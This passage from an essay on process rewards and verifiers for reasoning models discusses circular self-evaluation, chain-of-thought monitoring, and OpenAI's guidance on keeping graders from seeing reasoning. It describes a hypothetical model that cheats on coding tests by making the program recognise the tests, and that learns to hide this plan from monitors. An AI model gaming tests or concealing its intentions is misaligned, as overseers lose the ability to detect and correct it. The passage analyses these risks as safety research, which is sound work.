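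*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other in this way while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. It recommends measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability.

Some of the evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 has this problem. On 91 problems set by the team, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025) in every branch of mathematics tested, but its own final verifier graded the proofs. The same verifier measured how much revision improved the model's proofs. The quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier whose ratings had served as the reward. These gains may be real, but such tests can't show whether the proofs got better or were only better suited to the verifier.

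The competition results are much stronger evidence because people graded them. SPARK also avoids circular evaluation by testing its PRM against human labels and its solver against known answers. Using a judge from another model family only partly solves the problem, because different models can overlook the same gap in reasoning.

### Scoring private reasoning

Another objection applies to both PRMs and prompted critics, even if they make no mathematical mistakes. Developers can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

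Training on these scores can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. Suppose a model working on a coding task writes that it will make the program recognise the tests instead of solving the problem, and the scorer gives that step a low score. Training can then raise the score by making the model stop cheating, or by making it cheat without mentioning the plan. A scorer that sees only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

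OpenAI recommends against such grading because of this risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include keeping automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Under the guidelines, graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

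Keeping graders from seeing a model's chain of thought is difficult in practice. OpenAI reported that graders had accidentally seen it during the training of some recent models, and Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the exposure hadn't made the models harder to monitor. This evidence is reassuring about accidental exposure, but a PRM that deliberately scores every line of private reasoning would put more direct pressure on that reasoning.

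Current models also seem bad at disguising their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long chains. But these tests only measure whether a model can follow such instructions. Training could change what a model writes by making some sentences less likely, even if the model lacks that ability.

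Safety is also part of the case for process rewards. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that such rewards directly reinforce reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward may reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Much of the conflict disappears if the scorer reads only what the model submits. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades a proof and a self-assessment, both written for a reader, and a good proof is valuable however the model found it. But a tidy solution may not show how the model reached its answer. A solver like SPARK's writes its steps and then its answer, with no separate chain of thought, so a developer can't score its solution without also scoring its reasoning.
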